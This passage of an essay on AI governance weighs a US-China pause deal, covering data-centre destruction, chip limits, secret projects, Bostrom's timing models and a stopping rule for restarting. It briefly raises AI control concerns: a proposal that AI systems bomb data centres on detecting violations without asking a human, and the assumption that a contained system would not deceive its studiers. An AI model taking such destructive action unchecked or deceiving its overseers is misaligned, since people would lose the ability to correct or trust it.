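### Can the parties undo the build-up?

Plan A addresses this risk with a reversibility principle. If the deal fails, the parties destroy the data centres they have built since it began. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapses, he wants the world to return to roughly where it was before the deal.

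Under Plan A, new American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and new Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that neither country could defend data centres in such places, so it would wreck them itself as it withdrew. Both countries would then fall back on chips in "cold storage", divided roughly as they were before the deal.

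Forethought doubts that inspectors would detect a violation in time, or that a government could destroy the data centres before the other side moved troops in to defend them. Most of all, it doubts that a government would carry out its threat to destroy them. Plan A expects the United States to have 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent. If the United States broke the deal then and every country fell back on cold storage, their shares would become 80 and 8 per cent. By carrying out its threat, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. It would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. If the United States did the same to China, both would lose most of their physical economy.

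One fix Forethought suggests is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also give AI systems the power to destroy much of the world economy on a false alarm, even though the plan is meant to keep people from trusting AI too soon.

### Limiting chips instead

Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly, mainly because it's easier to change course later. If software turns out to be the more dangerous route, governments can allow more chips. If they begin by allowing more chips and the plan for destroying them looks unworkable, they have to persuade people to give up enormously valuable machines.

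*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* favors adding chips because inspectors can see and guard them, while algorithms leak. Plentiful chips also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as making models reason in readable text. Forethought accepts that this is a big advantage and isn't sure which arrangement is safer.

Limiting chips works only if software improves slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, five years of better algorithms under a fixed limit would have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 500. However, the paper's model also predicts that if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete will also grow half as fast. That can be true only if algorithms also improve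 more slowly, presumably because researchers need chips to test them. A limit on chips would then stay effective for longer than the 500-fold figure suggests.

### Secret projects

A government could also hide chips and keep working during the pause. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts this at about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal, and adds that the project would struggle to use legally available expert-level AI systems for its research without anyone noticing. *Five counterintuitive insights* still estimates a risk of around 20 per cent that a secret project overtakes the other parties to the deal or comes close enough to force them to act.

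Strict conditions can make this worse. If outsiders are to check the evidence for a restart, they need to see how developers train their systems, and a secret project can read whatever the developers publish. The same author estimates the trade-off:

| Policy | AI progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 38% | 90% |
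| Let selected auditors publish redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Keep research secret | 7% | 0% |

These are one person's guesses, but the direction is surely right. A condition that rests on public evidence gives up some protection against cheats.

Whether a government wants to cheat depends partly on how close the race is. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to pause or to race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both consider a loss of control bad enough compared with the benefit of winning, each does best by pausing. In their model, the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are level. Plan A would bring China much closer to the United States in the race, so it may reduce China's resentment of the deal while giving both countries more reason to break it.

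### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people alive today would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is then more than 40. This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it is not an argument against waiting a few years.

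Another of his models finds the best time to wait:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. With a risk of 15 per cent that falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives a wait of about 1.9 years. With a risk of 12 per cent that falls by a twelfth each year, it gives a wait of zero. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 2 percentage points.

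That threshold is too high, because the model gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Among eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With the real number, a fall of about 0.6 points would justify another year, and the second example would favour waiting.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study, so he would move quickly to that point and then pause, usually for months or a few years. This assumes that people could contain the system while they studied it, and that it would not deceive them.

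Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that these calculations leave out future generations and most of what living people actually want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one moral view and does not endorse it as the whole truth. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile. Another commenter thought Bostrom had ignored outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI.

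Delay would mean less wealth as well as more deaths, though the loss of wealth would be smaller than one might expect. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that even if AI were frozen at today's level, it would still transform the economy over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

### A permanent ban in disguise

A condition that nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban, even if it wasn't intended as one. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, and describes how it might happen without anyone deciding on it. Whoever is in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and their successors may feel the same. He considers this more likely under a single international body with broad discretion. He thinks that allowing development once it meets a safety standard might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that a sensible standard could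 be hard to specify precisely.

A condition such as "guaranteed safe" is especially vulnerable to this objection. A numerical risk limit is less vulnerable, because people can at least see how far they are from meeting it. An agreement could also require the parties to review any condition that nobody has come close to meeting within, say, ten years. The parties might conclude that the standard was wrong or that the technology was too dangerous, and they would have to defend their conclusion publicly.

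Others would accept a lasting ban. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Close the Gates* that superhuman general-purpose AI would upend society and probably be uncontrollable. He wanted hard limits on the compute used to train and run AI, verified by security features in the chips. Developers could then concentrate on systems that people understand and control, which he thought would still bring enormous benefits. On this view, more limited AI could deliver much of the medicine that Bostrom hopes for, so people wouldn't have to choose between superintelligence and ordinary death rates. But nobody knows how much it could deliver. Aguirre's ban would prevent far more medical progress if curing ageing takes superintelligence than if a good specialised system can do it.

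### What if superintelligence is far off?

A pause could also burden useful work without any benefit. One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doesn't think an intelligence explosion is approaching, because today's models learn deep new skills only when developers retrain them, which is slow. On this view, research that needs such skills has to wait for the next model, however fast the current one generates ideas. Another commenter replied that current models may already be good enough at technical work to help design a system without this weakness.

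Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Rodriguez and Cox report that he also says predictions of deep learning hitting a wall have a terrible record. That is a good reason not to rely on progress stalling, but it doesn't show that his date is right.

Stopping too early has other drawbacks. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes a hypothetical long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety researchers might have had to throw away most of their findings. People might also have decided that the pause was pointless and refused another when they needed it. The paper's guesses for the chance of a great future are 20 per cent with no slowdown, 50 per cent with ten years of crude compute limits, and 95 per cent with ten years of Plan A carried out well.

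This objection is strong against halting everything today, but weaker against conditions that apply only once a system can, for example, do most of the work of an AI researcher. If such systems are decades away, those conditions impose little burden in the meantime. The sceptical commenter would still worry about the chips, because having more of them makes an unexpected breakthrough more dangerous.

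### A stopping rule

These disputes are partly about when another year of waiting stops being worth it. Here is a simple rule, with invented numbers. Suppose that restarting now carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Waiting a year would lower it to 12 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the deal collapses during the year into a race that carries a 50 per cent risk. The total risk from waiting is:

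0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 50% = 13.9%

This is below 15 per cent, so the parties should wait. A year later the risk is 12 per cent. Suppose another year would lower it only to 11 per cent. Waiting again would then give a risk of 0.95 × 11% + 0.05 × 50% = 12.95%, which is above 12 per cent, so they should restart. Another year would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk below 10 per cent.

The disputants disagree about every input:

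| Input | Reason to wait | Reason to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of restarting now | Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost certain disaster | Amodei thinks careful developers can make it "very small" |
| Fall in risk from another year | Kokotajlo hopes that AI researchers will speed up alignment | Barnett and Scher think safety could take decades |
| Chance of collapse | Roussel and colleagues think that pausing can serve each state's interests | *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports an estimate of about 50 per cent in ten years |
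| Risk after a collapse | Plan A would destroy the new data centres | Forethought expects an overhang to make the race more dangerous |

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the choice between waiting and restarting. In the first year, waiting is better only if the chance of collapse that year is below about 7.9 per cent. A 50 per cent chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about 6.7 per cent a year, so the parties should wait. If a secret project separately has a 20 per cent chance of causing the deal to collapse over the same period, the total chance of collapse is about 8.8 per cent a year, and they should restart. They should also restart if the chance of collapse stays at 5 per cent a year but an overhang raises the risk of the race from 50 to 80 per cent.

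Barnett and Scher expect slow progress but want a long halt. This is consistent with the rule because the rule covers only one year. Suppose a research programme achieves nothing for two years and then cuts the risk from 12 to 3 per cent in the third. The parties would restart if they considered only the next year. Over three years, the chance of collapse is about 14 per cent, but the total risk from waiting is about 9.7 per cent, which is below the 12 per cent risk of restarting now, so they should wait.

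The rule also leaves out the benefits people forgo. In the first year, the chance that a person alive today dies, either in a catastrophe or of something else while waiting, is about 14.6 per cent at the world's actual death rate, which still favours waiting. At Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40, the chance is about 16 per cent, which favours a restart.

Finally, the rule assumes somebody will restart eventually. If a permanent halt had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 92 per cent chance of failing within 50 years, and the total risk would be about 46 per cent. If the yearly chance of collapse were 0.1 per cent, the total risk over a century would be under 5 per cent, and never restarting would be safer than restarting at a 12 per cent risk. The case for a permanent ban therefore depends on an agreement far more durable than Plan A expects.
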